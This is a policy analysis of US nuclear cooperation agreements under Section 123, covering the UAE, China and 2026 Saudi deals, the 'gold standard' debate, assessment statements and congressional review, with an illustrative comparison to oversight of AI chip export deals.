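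The UAE agreement also gives the United States a right to have nuclear material removed from the country, modelled on the 1981 agreement with Egypt. In "exceptional circumstances" of proliferation concern, the United States may require the UAE to send covered plutonium or enriched uranium to the United States or a third country. According to President Obama's message to Congress, the right depends on those circumstances, so the United States would not need to prove a breach. A regional war might qualify if it put a fuel store at risk of capture.

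If Saudi Arabia built a centrifuge plant without American technology or covered uranium and placed it under IAEA safeguards, the statutory minimum in paragraph (4) would not let the United States recall anything. Under the UAE's terms, a similar plant would give the United States the right to demand back every reactor part and fuel assembly it had supplied.

Physically removing the exports would be hard. Fresh fuel is easy to ship, but used fuel must cool for years in a pond and then travel in heavy shielded casks. A large reactor discharges very roughly 20 tonnes of used fuel a year. Over 20 years, that comes to about 870 assemblies if each holds 460 kg of uranium, as in the earlier example. Together they would contain some 3.5 to 4.3 tonnes of plutonium. If each cask held 20 assemblies, removing them would take more than 40 cask loads. The United States would also need somewhere to put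 the fuel.

A reactor is even harder to take back, because its pressure vessel weighs hundreds of tonnes, becomes radioactive in use and sits inside a thick concrete building. Returning the reactor would mean dismantling the power station, whereas chips could travel by ordinary freight.

The two sides would also argue over compensation. The UAE agreement provides for "fair market value", but Article 13 gives no method for calculating it. A working reactor may be worth billions of dollars to its owner, but once cut into radioactive pieces it is mostly a disposal cost. The partner would also lose electricity, for which Article 13 provides no payment.

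Even a clear right depends on the partner's cooperation. Disputes under the UAE agreement go to negotiation, consultation or another peaceful method that both governments accept, so neither can force the other into court. A government that had just tested a bomb would have little reason to hand over its remaining plutonium. The right is probably most useful earlier, while the partner still wants good relations, as a lawful basis for demanding small, portable stocks of fresh fuel or separated plutonium.

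The United States appears never to have used the right of return in paragraph (4), partly because the triggers are narrow. Outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested a nuclear device since 1978, and none had a Section 123 agreement in force at the time.

### China, 1985 to 1998

Two special Acts of Congress, rather than Section 129, caused the longest interruption of an agreement. The interruption began before the United States had exported anything under that agreement.

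Negotiations with China started in 1981. The main obstacle was the requirement for American consent to reprocessing and enrichment, which China considered an infringement of its sovereignty. The two sides initialled a text during President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984, but reports that Chinese technicians were helping Pakistan's weapons programme delayed the signing until 23 July 1985. Reagan sent the agreement to Congress the next day.

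China had refused IAEA safeguards on American supplies, and the Atomic Energy Act did not require them because China was a nuclear-weapon state. The agreement instead promised later arrangements for exchanging information and visits. Its wording on consent was also weak. The NRC's acting chairman told Reagan that the text met the legal requirements, but that he would have preferred a clear statement of American consent rights. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) notes that his memorandum was classified at the time.

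Representative Edward Markey, the agreement's leading critic in the House, argued that the text did not meet the requirements of paragraphs (1) and (7) and so needed a presidential exemption. He also attacked China's assurances about its exports, saying that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy and that Chinese officials had nodded but not signed. A State Department official later confirmed that China had given one important assurance, to require safeguards on its exports, only orally.

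Congress approved the agreement with conditions. The Senate passed the resolution by voice vote, the House by 307 to 112, and Reagan signed it on 16 December 1985. Before any exports, the President had to certify that:

- the arrangements for information and visits would be effective in ensuring peaceful use;
- China had given more information about its non-proliferation policy and was not in violation of the part of Section 129 that applies to all countries;
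- a promise to consider Chinese requests "favorably" would not prejudice American decisions on reprocessing.

The President also had to report on China's record and then wait 30 days of continuous congressional session. Section 129 normally lets exports continue unless the President finds misconduct, but exports to China could not begin until the President certified that there was none.

The agreement took effect on 30 December 1985, but neither Reagan nor President George H. W. Bush made the certifications. The Clinton administration later explained that the United States had withheld them because of continuing contacts between Chinese entities and people connected with Pakistan's weapons programme.

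The US can suspend nuclear cooperation for reasons other than a breach of the agreement. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed or wounded hundreds, perhaps thousands, of demonstrators in Beijing. Congress responded with broad sanctions, which became law on 16 February 1990 and formally suspended nuclear cooperation with China. To lift the suspension, a President had to make the 1985 certifications, also certify that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" against helping other countries acquire nuclear explosives, and report either that China had made progress on political reform or that resuming cooperation was in the national interest.

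In the 1990s, American reactor companies pressed to resume nuclear trade with China, hoping to sell into a market worth as much as $50 billion. China issued new nuclear export regulations in September 1997. In October, just before a summit in Washington, it joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter to begin no new nuclear projects in Iran. Many members of Congress still had doubts, and the House voted 393 to 29 to extend Congress's review from 30 days to 120, but the longer period never took effect.

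Clinton made the certifications on 12 January 1998. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998), he relied on the national-interest option rather than political reform. The letter also described a right to confirm the use of American exports through on-site visits, under arrangements the two governments had initialled in 1987. The review period ended on 18 March without a law blocking the exports, almost 13 years after Reagan submitted the agreement.

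Congress then added a rule that the government must notify it when licensing nuclear exports to a non-NATO country that has tested a nuclear device. The notice must cover any conduct in the previous two years that falls under the Section 129 triggers that apply to all countries, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

### Has the threat deterred anyone?

China offers the best evidence that withholding trade can change a government's behaviour. Between 1984 and 1997 it joined the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the exporters' committee. It made the promise about Iran when it wanted the agreement to take effect. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told Congress in 1998 that China would know that breaking its commitments would endanger future cooperation. Euratom also agreed to talks after the United States stopped licensing exports to it in 1978, although it conceded little for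 years.

The timing of China's steps suggests that American pressure mattered, but China was also seeking better relations with Washington. The pressure came from an offer to start nuclear trade. A threat to stop existing trade may work differently, because stopping it could also hurt the supplier.

China's conduct while it waited for exports is less encouraging. According to Clinton's report, China's nuclear cooperation with Iran began in June 1985, a month before the signing in Washington. China's contacts with Pakistan's nuclear programme continued after Congress set its conditions. By 2015, long after American exports had begun, China had built two power reactors in Pakistan and agreed to build three more. The reactors were to be under IAEA safeguards, so they were not clear evidence of help with a bomb, but the US government considered the continued construction inconsistent with China's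 commitments to other nuclear suppliers.

By then a cutoff would also have been expensive for the United States. In 2007 Westinghouse had announced an $8 billion sale of four reactors to China, and the Commerce Department ranked China as the top export market for American nuclear goods and services.

Successful deterrence is hard to see, because a government that drops a plan for fear of losing its fuel supply has no reason to announce it. The threat of a cutoff should be strongest against a partner that relies on American fuel and parts and cannot easily replace them. Saudi Arabia is not yet in that position. The Arms Control Association reports that Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". If he meant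 it, losing American nuclear exports would probably not stop him.

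## Should every partner get the same terms?

In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Saudi Arabia made no such promise in 2026, and its agreement describes how the two governments could approve a Saudi enrichment plant. Both agreements contain the nine guarantees in Section 123. The dispute is over what else the United States should demand, and whether it should demand the same of every partner. That second question also arises when chip export rules sort countries into tiers.

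### What the UAE promised

The UAE's terms, known as the "gold standard", ban enrichment and reprocessing and require the country to adopt the Additional Protocol.

Under the ban, which Kerr and Nikitin quote, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or carry out any enrichment or reprocessing there. Unlike the consent right in paragraph (7), the ban covers all material, so even a centrifuge plant with Chinese equipment and Kazakh uranium would break the agreement. The ban applies only inside the UAE, so the country can still pay foreign companies to enrich uranium for its fuel.

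The agreement also required the UAE to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any nuclear exports under it. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, and the protocol followed a year later.

The protocol helps inspectors look for a secret plant, but it doesn't stop a government from building a declared one. The ban rules out a declared plant, along with the trained staff and centrifuge parts that a government could use for a secret one. It also makes evidence easier to interpret, because any enrichment would be a breach. Some writers use "gold standard" for the ban alone, while members of Congress often mean the ban and the protocol together.

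### From a model to a case-by-case policy

President Obama told Congress in May 2009 that the UAE agreement could serve as a model for the region. State Department spokesman P. J. Crowley called it "the gold standard" on 5 August 2010, although according to Kerr and Nikitin the administration generally avoided the term. In December 2013, after an internal review, the administration announced that it would not require every partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing and would consider each country individually.

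The next two new agreements differed accordingly. Taiwan's, signed that same month, contains a binding pledge not to enrich or reprocess. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so it had little room to refuse. Vietnam's, signed in May 2014, has only a statement in its preamble that Vietnam intends to buy fuel on international markets instead of acquiring sensitive technology. Vietnam could change its mind without breaching the agreement. Some members of Congress were unhappy, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Congress did not pursue a resolution to block it.

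Saudi Arabia's record shows that a country may not keep to such a statement. In a non-binding memorandum with the United States in 2008, it said it intended to rely on the international fuel market "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". The text, published by the U.S. Department of Energy, also acknowledged the "essential role" of the Additional Protocol. By 2019 the Saudi energy minister was saying, "We want to go for the full cycle", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026).

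In practice, the case-by-case policy meant a stricter rule for the Middle East than for elsewhere. The United States insisted on a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and both sets of talks stalled. It later dropped this regional rule too, in its agreement with Saudi Arabia.

### Attempts to make the standard law

The Additional Protocol is the condition Congress has come closest to requiring by law. Under a reporting rule in the defence law for fiscal year 2020, if a new partner has no protocol, the President must justify the agreement and then wait 90 days before sending Congress the required proliferation assessment. The rule doesn't prohibit such agreements, and it exempts countries that already had one in effect on 19 June 2019.

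Other efforts focused on Saudi Arabia. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress limited Export-Import Bank support for nuclear exports to the country until it met non-proliferation conditions. Some members introduced bills under which a Saudi agreement could take effect only if Congress voted for it. Then-Senator Marco Rubio and Senator Edward Markey wrote a bill to make Saudi Arabia accept both parts of the gold standard, but it did not pass. Kerr and Nikitin cite a Senate bill in the current Congress, S. 4243, and an amendment to another, S. 2296, as part of the debate over requiring the protocol from all partners.

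Because no statute required the standard, politicians could easily withdraw their support for it. As Secretary of State, Rubio joined the Energy Secretary in submitting the Saudi agreement to the President. The Arms Control Association reported that Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. A year later he was assuring doubtful Republicans that the agreement had sufficient safeguards, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

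### The arguments and the record

Supporters of uniform terms worry that if the United States grants one government an exception, the next will ask for it too, and rival suppliers can cite it. *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, asks how Washington would have responded if Russia had offered to build an enrichment plant in Assad's Syria and promised that Russian inspectors would prevent misuse.

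A restriction may also be easier to accept if a partner's neighbours have accepted it. And if negotiators cannot waive a condition, a partner gains little by holding out for an exception. Saudi Arabia held out from 2012 and eventually obtained one.

These arguments assume that partners want American cooperation enough to accept the terms. Supporters of a case-by-case policy doubt this, because many governments see enrichment as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and dislike depending on others for fuel. In their view, a partner that refuses will buy from Russia or China, and the United States will lose its consent rights and its influence over training, security and regulation. The Trump administration's report to Congress said that American "inaction and indecision" had helped competitors, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts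 warn*.

The main cases since 2009 give each side something.

| Partner | Terms on enrichment and reprocessing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Binding ban | Agreement in force, 2009 |
| Taiwan | Binding ban | Agreement in force, 2014 |
| Vietnam | Non-binding statement in the preamble | Agreement in force, 2014 |
| South Korea | A joint commission may approve enrichment below 20 per cent | Agreement in force, 2015; talks on a programme in 2026 |
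| Jordan | The United States demanded a binding ban | No agreement |
| Saudi Arabia | The United States demanded a binding ban, then dropped it | Signed in 2026 after more than a decade of talks |

The United States therefore can't obtain the ban from everyone. But rivals did not quickly win the market when it refused to compromise. Jordan chose a Russian supplier in 2013 but abandoned the project in 2018. Saudi Arabia began approaching foreign companies in 2017 and extended its bidding several times, but had not announced a reactor contract by September 2026. The United States may also have some control over rival bids, because foreign exports containing American technology can require US consent. South Korea's reactors, for example, are derived from an American design.

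The argument about rivals is weaker still for enrichment plants. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members include both countries, has advised suppliers to export enrichment or reprocessing technology only if the buyer has an Additional Protocol or, until it does, suitable safeguards arrangements with the IAEA. The guideline is not binding, but Russia also has a commercial reason to withhold enrichment technology. Its state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of each reactor, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less of that fuel.

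The record thus supports some flexibility on reactor sales, but it doesn't show that the United States must help a partner enrich uranium. The Vietnamese agreement doesn't ban enrichment, but it doesn't set out a way for Vietnam to get an enrichment plant. A similar Saudi agreement would have left open whether Saudi Arabia could enrich, although Saudi Arabia might not have signed it.

### The UAE's equal-treatment clause

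The UAE protected itself against a neighbour getting a better deal. An "Agreed Minute" to its agreement provides that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If the UAE asks, the United States must consult it about "the possibility of amending" the agreement to match. The clause made it less risky for the UAE to be the first in the region to accept the ban.

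The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes this as a right to revisit the agreement. The UAE can insist on talks, but the quoted wording does not automatically cancel its ban. The ban and the penalties for breaking it remain until the two governments amend the agreement, and the amendment would presumably have to go through Congress.

The United States and the UAE could disagree about what equal treatment requires. The UAE could argue that a possible route to enrichment is better than a ban, so the Saudi agreement triggers the clause as soon as it takes effect. American officials could reply that Saudi Arabia may not enrich covered uranium without US consent and has gained only a study. The UAE's case would be much stronger if the United States later approved a Saudi plant.

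Other governments have no such clause but could still cite the Saudi terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Washington has already opened the door for South Korea. Iran may be the hardest case, since it has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states don't face. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump has suggested that Iran should suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia could have enrichment technology on its soil much sooner. Davenport reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) that Republican Senator John Barrasso warned the Saudi agreement could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

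Any new regional demand for enrichment would have other causes besides the agreement. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* points out that Iran attacked almost every country in the region in 2026, and predicts that many of their leaders will conclude that they would benefit from a nuclear deterrent. A uniform American ban would not remove that motive, though it could deny those countries American help in acting on it.

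### What the Saudi agreement allows

The published text, House Document 119-191, does not authorise enrichment immediately. It creates a sequence of studies and decisions:

1. A two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study begins when the agreement takes effect. (Conversion turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.)
2. The study examines the options for enriching uranium covered by the agreement, including technology that the United States could develop or demonstrate at home and later deploy in Saudi Arabia. It must consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards.
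3. The two governments then consult on transferring sensitive plants or technology and on the approvals that each would need at home.
4. If they agree in writing to allow enrichment, they draw up "arrangements and procedures" for it, within the 5 per cent limit.
5. A separate study must come before any rise to 20 per cent.

If the agreement takes effect in mid-December 2026, the main study should end in mid-December 2028, about five weeks before the next President takes office. The Columbia scholars think it unlikely that the current administration could complete the remaining steps, so the next administration would probably decide.

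The commercial case for a Saudi plant looks weak. Saudi Arabia plans two large reactors and could buy their fuel abroad. A joint IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency publication described the country's known uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. But Saudi officials also want to export fuel, and the study could give weight to that plan or to American companies' interest in building the plant.

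The possible 20 per cent limit is harder to justify, because only some advanced and research reactors use uranium enriched to near that level, and such uranium is much closer to weapons grade than ordinary fuel is.

### How people read the agreement

The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) reports that President Trump posted "There will be no enrichment of material!" after the signing. That is true initially, but the agreement allows for enrichment later. Trump also made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. The Biden administration had also linked nuclear cooperation to Saudi relations with Israel, so the bargaining over Saudi Arabia's terms has involved much more than non-proliferation.

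The administration maintains that the agreement meets the highest non-proliferation standards. Critics object that it omits both parts of the gold standard even though Saudi leaders have threatened to match an Iranian bomb. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey want Congress to reject it, and warn that better terms for Saudi Arabia could lead other countries to reconsider their commitments, according to Gulf News' *2 US senators move to block Saudi nuclear deal*. Cato opposes the agreement on broader grounds, arguing that the United States would face pressure to defend Saudi nuclear plants in a war and that Saudi Arabia could threaten further nuclear advances to win more concessions. Adding the gold standard would not address the concern about defending the plants.

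One Columbia scholar found the published text "far more reassuring" than the early press reports because it gives the United States an effective veto over enrichment and reprocessing. That veto depends partly on Saudi Arabia dealing only with American suppliers. Saudi Arabia has agreed to use "Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and "all other aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle", but the two governments can add any company to the list by written agreement. The veto could also lapse after ten years for uranium with no American connection, if the reported ten-year wait is real and the study rejects an American-built plant.

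Another of the Columbia scholars suggests that cooperation would be less risky if Saudi Arabia bought large conventional reactors instead of designs that need fuel enriched to nearly 20 per cent, made arrangements for its used fuel, and adopted the Additional Protocol. Robert Einhorn, the former American negotiator, earlier proposed a compromise on the ban itself, in which Saudi Arabia would make a binding promise not to enrich or reprocess for 15 years. A newspaper editorial archived as News Sniffer's *Will the U.S. Help the Saudis Get a Nuclear Weapon?* called this worth trying if stricter terms proved unobtainable. Unlike the reported ten-year wait, the promise would also have ruled out an American-built plant during that time, but it would still have given the UAE grounds to ask for an expiry date on its own ban.

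## What must the government tell Congress about the risk, and could chip deals carry a similar statement?

Section 123 requires the State Department to explain the terms of every agreement in a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. The department must compare the text with each of the nine requirements and assess whether the safeguards, other controls and promises of peaceful use are adequate to keep American help out of weapons and other military uses. Assessing adequacy involves much more judgement than comparing the text, and most of the argument about the Saudi statement concerns adequacy.

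### The statement, the annex and the President's finding

The statement is unclassified, but it has a classified annex summarising the relevant secret information. The State Department must prepare the annex in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the President must give the two foreign affairs committees the unclassified statement at the start but does not have to give Congress the annex until the second review period begins, although presidents usually send both together.

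The statement must also cover any approvals that the United States gives in advance. *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (Obama, 2009) referred members to the statement for an analysis of the advance approval in the UAE's Agreed Minute.

The President finds, in a document separate from the assessment statement, that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and pose no "unreasonable risk" to it. The Arms Control Association describes this finding as part of the assessment statement, but Kerr and Nikitin list the two separately. President Obama also listed them separately when he sent Congress the China agreement, in the White House's *Message to Congress*.

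The President need only state a conclusion, without the reasons the State Department has to give. The President can also accept some risk in return for other benefits, such as influence over the partner or orders for American companies, because the test is whether the risk is "unreasonable". President Trump signed the Saudi determination on 16 July 2026, four days before his Energy Secretary signed the agreement and more than five weeks before Congress received the statement.

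The department that negotiates an agreement therefore also writes the main assessment of it. Few negotiators would conclude that their own safeguards were inadequate, so consulting the intelligence agencies is an important check. The results go into the annex, which the public can't read.

### Section 1264 and the Saudi report

Section 1264 of the defence law for fiscal year 2020 blocks the assessment statement for a new partner that has not implemented an Additional Protocol. Congress needs that statement to begin the review required before the agreement can take effect.

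The President can lift the block by sending a report to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses and then waiting 90 days. The report must explain how the agreement would serve American security and defence without helping nuclear weapons to spread. The President does not need the committees to accept the explanation, so Section 1264 gives Congress early warning and written reasons but no additional veto.

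According to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the Saudi agreement was the first to need this procedure, because every other partner since 2020 had signed a protocol. The Saudi government objected to the protocol on sovereignty grounds and believed it would let inspectors go anywhere in the country. Just Security replies that the IAEA needs solid information about suspicious nuclear activity before it can ask to inspect a site.

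The Trump administration sent its report around 24 November 2025, about a week after the two governments announced that they had finished negotiating. It could therefore have submitted the assessment statement from about 22 February 2026, but didn't until 24 August. Section 1264 caused little of that delay. The ministers did not sign the agreement until July, and Trump then held it back over Saudi Arabia's relations with Israel, according to War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026).

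The administration did not publish the report. The Arms Control Association obtained a copy and published an excerpt in February, and Reuters also saw a copy (Al-Monitor, 2026). Much of the report's argument is about commerce and influence. The administration wanted to rebuild American leadership in the nuclear market, and it argued that a reliable Saudi electricity grid would help American bases there. On proliferation, it claimed that the agreement would "significantly reduce the risk" and that American involvement would make the Saudi programme more transparent.

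That is a stronger claim than Section 1264 requires, and the administration gave little evidence for it. In the Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026), Kelsey Davenport notes that the report did not compare the proposed bilateral safeguards with the Additional Protocol or explain what the United States would do if Saudi Arabia misused American technology. It also left unclear whether Saudi Arabia would enrich uranium at home. The documents sent in August, after the two governments had signed, answered some of these questions because they included the safeguards agreement and the enrichment terms.

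Davenport also worries that other governments will ask for safeguards of their own design instead of the protocol, which could overburden the IAEA and weaken the common standard. The administration hopes to reach 20 nuclear business deals around the world, according to PBS, so the concern is practical. A President could make the same exception for another new partner just by sending another report and waiting another 90 days.

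### What the State Department wrote about Saudi Arabia

In the unclassified Saudi statement, the State Department goes through the nine requirements and concludes that the agreement "contains strong nonproliferation terms". It also discusses the country's record, including reports that Saudi Arabia worked with China on a plant to turn uranium ore into yellowcake, an early step in making fuel, and the Saudi government's denial of those reports.

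The department did include some unwelcome facts. It wrote that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia has promised not to pass on American nuclear goods without permission, and would need such regulations to stop a Saudi company from doing so. The department also described the crown prince's remarks about matching an Iranian bomb as "concerning public statements".

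But the department then countered those remarks by citing Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful nuclear energy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association objects that the department gave no good reason to believe the commitments over the threats, and did not adequately explain why Saudi Arabia refuses the protocol. The department said the bilateral safeguards give "added confidence" against diversion, which is a fairly modest claim and doesn't cover the risk of a secret plant.

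Other objections concern subjects the department left out. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington research institute that wants Congress to oppose the agreement. In FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), Andrea Stricker criticises the department for not examining whether Turkey, Egypt or the UAE would respond by seeking enrichment or reprocessing themselves. She also finds no explanation of how the United States could restrain Iranian enrichment after allowing enrichment in a rival country. The Arms Control Association adds that the department did not discuss the effect of departing from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guideline on the protocol.

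The department argued that the agreement would draw Saudi Arabia towards American suppliers and away from Russian and Chinese ones. Stricker replies that there is no public evidence that Russia or China offered enrichment or conversion.

### What stayed classified

In late September 2026 the *Washington Post* reported on the classified papers Congress had received. According to Israel National News' *US intelligence*, which relayed the story, the papers included an intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. The papers also included a State Department assessment that officials called more optimistic about the safeguards and Saudi assurances.

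"Has not ruled out" is a weak finding, because it does not mean that Saudi Arabia has decided to build a bomb, and the crown prince had already said publicly that he might want one. The difference between the two assessments matters more, since it suggests that parts of the government did not share the department's confidence. But the officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was or what evidence was behind it.

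Some of the terms are also secret, and they may be incomplete. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat who strongly opposes the agreement, read the classified portion and said it contained a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal Opening the Door*, 2026). He did not say publicly what the page was for. If it was meant for a substantive term, no assessment written in August could have covered that term. A bipartisan group of senators has asked the administration to declassify more, including the two side letters.

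### How good a defence is there?

The State Department told the *Post* that the agreement had the "strongest nonproliferation standards diplomatically achievable". That may be true, but Section 123 requires the department to assess whether the controls are adequate, and the best terms that Saudi Arabia would accept could still be inadequate.

A War on the Rocks contributor offers a better defence, based on the agreement's text. He had criticised the agreement in July from press reports, but found the official version much better. Because the joint study covers conversion as well as enrichment, he thinks Saudi Arabia would not gain the ability to make large amounts of centrifuge feed for a secret programme while the study is under way. He argues that any country without fuel-cycle plants would pose the same basic risk, and that the agreement should not be judged differently because the partner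 is Saudi Arabia.

His last point holds for the first of the department's two tasks, because the nine requirements are the same for every non-nuclear-weapon state. It is less convincing for the second, because controls that are adequate for a government with no interest in a bomb may be inadequate for one whose leaders have threatened to get one. The critics therefore have a good case that the department should have examined Saudi intentions more closely. Their complaint about Turkey and Egypt has less support in the statute, which does not require the department to assess how other countries will react. The President could weigh those reactions when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable, but does not have to publish the reasoning.

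The department also could not assess a Saudi enrichment plant in detail, because nobody has yet chosen the plant's technology, owner or site. If the governments later approve a plant through a subsequent arrangement, Section 131 allows the Secretary of State to write a new assessment statement but does not require it. Congress could therefore be relying on an assessment from 2026 for the most sensitive decision under the agreement.

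### An illustration for chips

A large AI chip deal could carry a similar statement. The table gives an illustrative outline, which does not come from any bill or agency. The right-hand column lists some existing or pending rules that would supply part of the information.

| Heading | What officials would have to answer | Related rules |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and capability | How many chips, how powerful, and how much computing could they do together? | Licences and export filings record what companies ship |
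| Diversion risk | Could someone resell or smuggle the chips, and who would notice? | Validated data centres keep inventories; the Chip Security Act would add location checks or audits |
| Remote access by third parties | Who could rent the computing, and for what? | Applicants for validated status describe their customers; a November 2026 interim rule concerns Chinese renters |
| Site security | What kind of attacker could the site stop, and which model weights would it hold? | Applicants describe their physical security and access controls |
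| Ties to rival states | Who owns, finances and supplies the operator, and what has the host government promised? | Officials can consider this when they review a licence |
| Effect on the US lead | Would the deal strengthen American companies or move scarce computing abroad? | Export control law requires a narrower review of effects on the defence industrial base |

BIS therefore already collects some of the information a statement would need, especially from data centres that apply for validated status. A statement would add a single published judgement of the whole deal. At present, an official might review one company's application without having to consider the combined effect of all the licences for that country.

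For example, a deal might cover 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, the amount of training computation at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply to a model. Under the first heading, officials would have to say that the site could train such a model in a month. Congress would learn more from that than from the number of chips. Under the second, officials would have to cover repairs. At the failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year found at the American supercomputing centre, staff would replace about 450 chips a year, and somebody would need to check that the discarded chips were faulty and had not gone to a smuggler.

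An unclassified text could give the totals, the main conditions and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A restricted annex could hold customers' names, detailed security plans and intelligence about front companies. Companies could fairly ask to keep some commercial details in the annex, although officials could also use it to hide weak conditions. The Commerce Department did not set out the "rigorous" requirements in the November 2025 authorisation for Humain in Saudi Arabia, so that case would be a natural test of what should be public.

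The State Department can also check a nuclear agreement against the nine requirements. Chip deals have no equivalent requirements, and until Congress writes some, officials could assess only whether a deal's controls seem adequate.

The part of the statement on how a deal would affect the US lead would be the hardest to write honestly. Supporters of a deal could argue that a refusal would send the buyer to a Chinese supplier, much as the administration argued about Saudi reactors. Congress could ask for evidence that the Chinese supplier can deliver comparable chips in the same quantity. Stricker found that kind of evidence missing from the case for Saudi enrichment. Congress could also require the unclassified text to disclose any serious disagreement by the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department both promotes and controls American exports, so its judgement would need at least as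 much outside checking as the State Department's.

A chip statement would also go out of date sooner. A reactor keeps much the same equipment throughout its life, but a data centre might replace its chips within a few years and have several times as much computing power in the same building. Officials would need to revise the statement after such an upgrade, or when a new kind of customer arrived, even if the agreement had decades left to run.

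## Can Congress stop an agreement?

Congress can stop a Section 123 agreement, but it has never done so through the procedure in the Atomic Energy Act. To reject an ordinary agreement, both houses must pass a resolution against it within a fixed period, and the President who proposed the agreement can veto that resolution. Members have had more influence when a President needed their votes or wanted to avoid a fight.

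### Thirty days, then sixty

The review begins with at least 30 days of continuous session in which the President consults the two foreign affairs committees. Congress can use the special procedure for accepting or rejecting the agreement only in the 60 days that follow.

Kerr and Nikitin explain that each house automatically receives a joint resolution on the agreement at the start of the 60 days. Like a bill, it becomes law if both houses pass it and the President signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. The statute fixes the wording, which says only that Congress does or does not favour the agreement. The two committees are supposed to hold hearings and recommend a decision. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 45 days, it loses control of it and the full house can take it up, so a chair cannot kill the resolution by never scheduling a vote, as chairs normally can with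 a bill.

The floor rules also favour a quick decision in the Senate. Opponents of most bills can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. For these resolutions, the law limits debate to ten hours and bars amendments, so a simple majority can pass one. In the House, the law allows the Rules Committee to arrange a quick vote but doesn't require it to. The majority party's leaders control that committee and can let the review period run out without a vote.

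The ban on amendments keeps the vote simple, but it also prevents members from using this procedure to approve an agreement on the condition that the President improves it. To do that, they must pass an ordinary law.

### Which days count

A "continuous session" includes every calendar day, even weekends and other days when Congress does not meet, except when either house has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. Under the Constitution, neither house can adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent, which they give through the concurrent resolution.

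A house can avoid needing the other house's consent by holding a "pro forma" session every few days. These sessions may last a minute or two with almost nobody present, so members can be at home for weeks while the count of days continues.

If a two-year Congress adjourns for the final time before the review is complete, the count restarts from zero when the new Congress meets. A President who submits an agreement late in a Congress therefore risks having it reviewed by a different set of members.

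### Who needs the votes

If the President exempts an agreement from any of the nine requirements, inaction by Congress has the opposite effect.

| | Ordinary agreement | Exempted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution before Congress | Disapproval | Approval |
| If Congress does nothing | The agreement may enter into force | The agreement cannot enter into force |
| What supporters need | One-third of either house, plus one vote, to sustain a veto | A majority of both houses |
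| What opponents need | Two-thirds of both houses to override a veto | A majority of either house, or no vote at all |

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The President can therefore save an ordinary agreement with the support of 34 senators, even if the rest of Congress opposes it, but an exempted agreement with the same support would fail.

The President initially decides whether an agreement needs an exemption. If the Reagan administration had accepted Representative Markey's argument in 1985 that the China agreement needed one, it would have had to win votes of approval in both houses, not just avoid a vote of disapproval. The rule gives negotiators a good reason to obtain all nine guarantees, but also a reason to settle for vague wording that they can describe as meeting the requirements.

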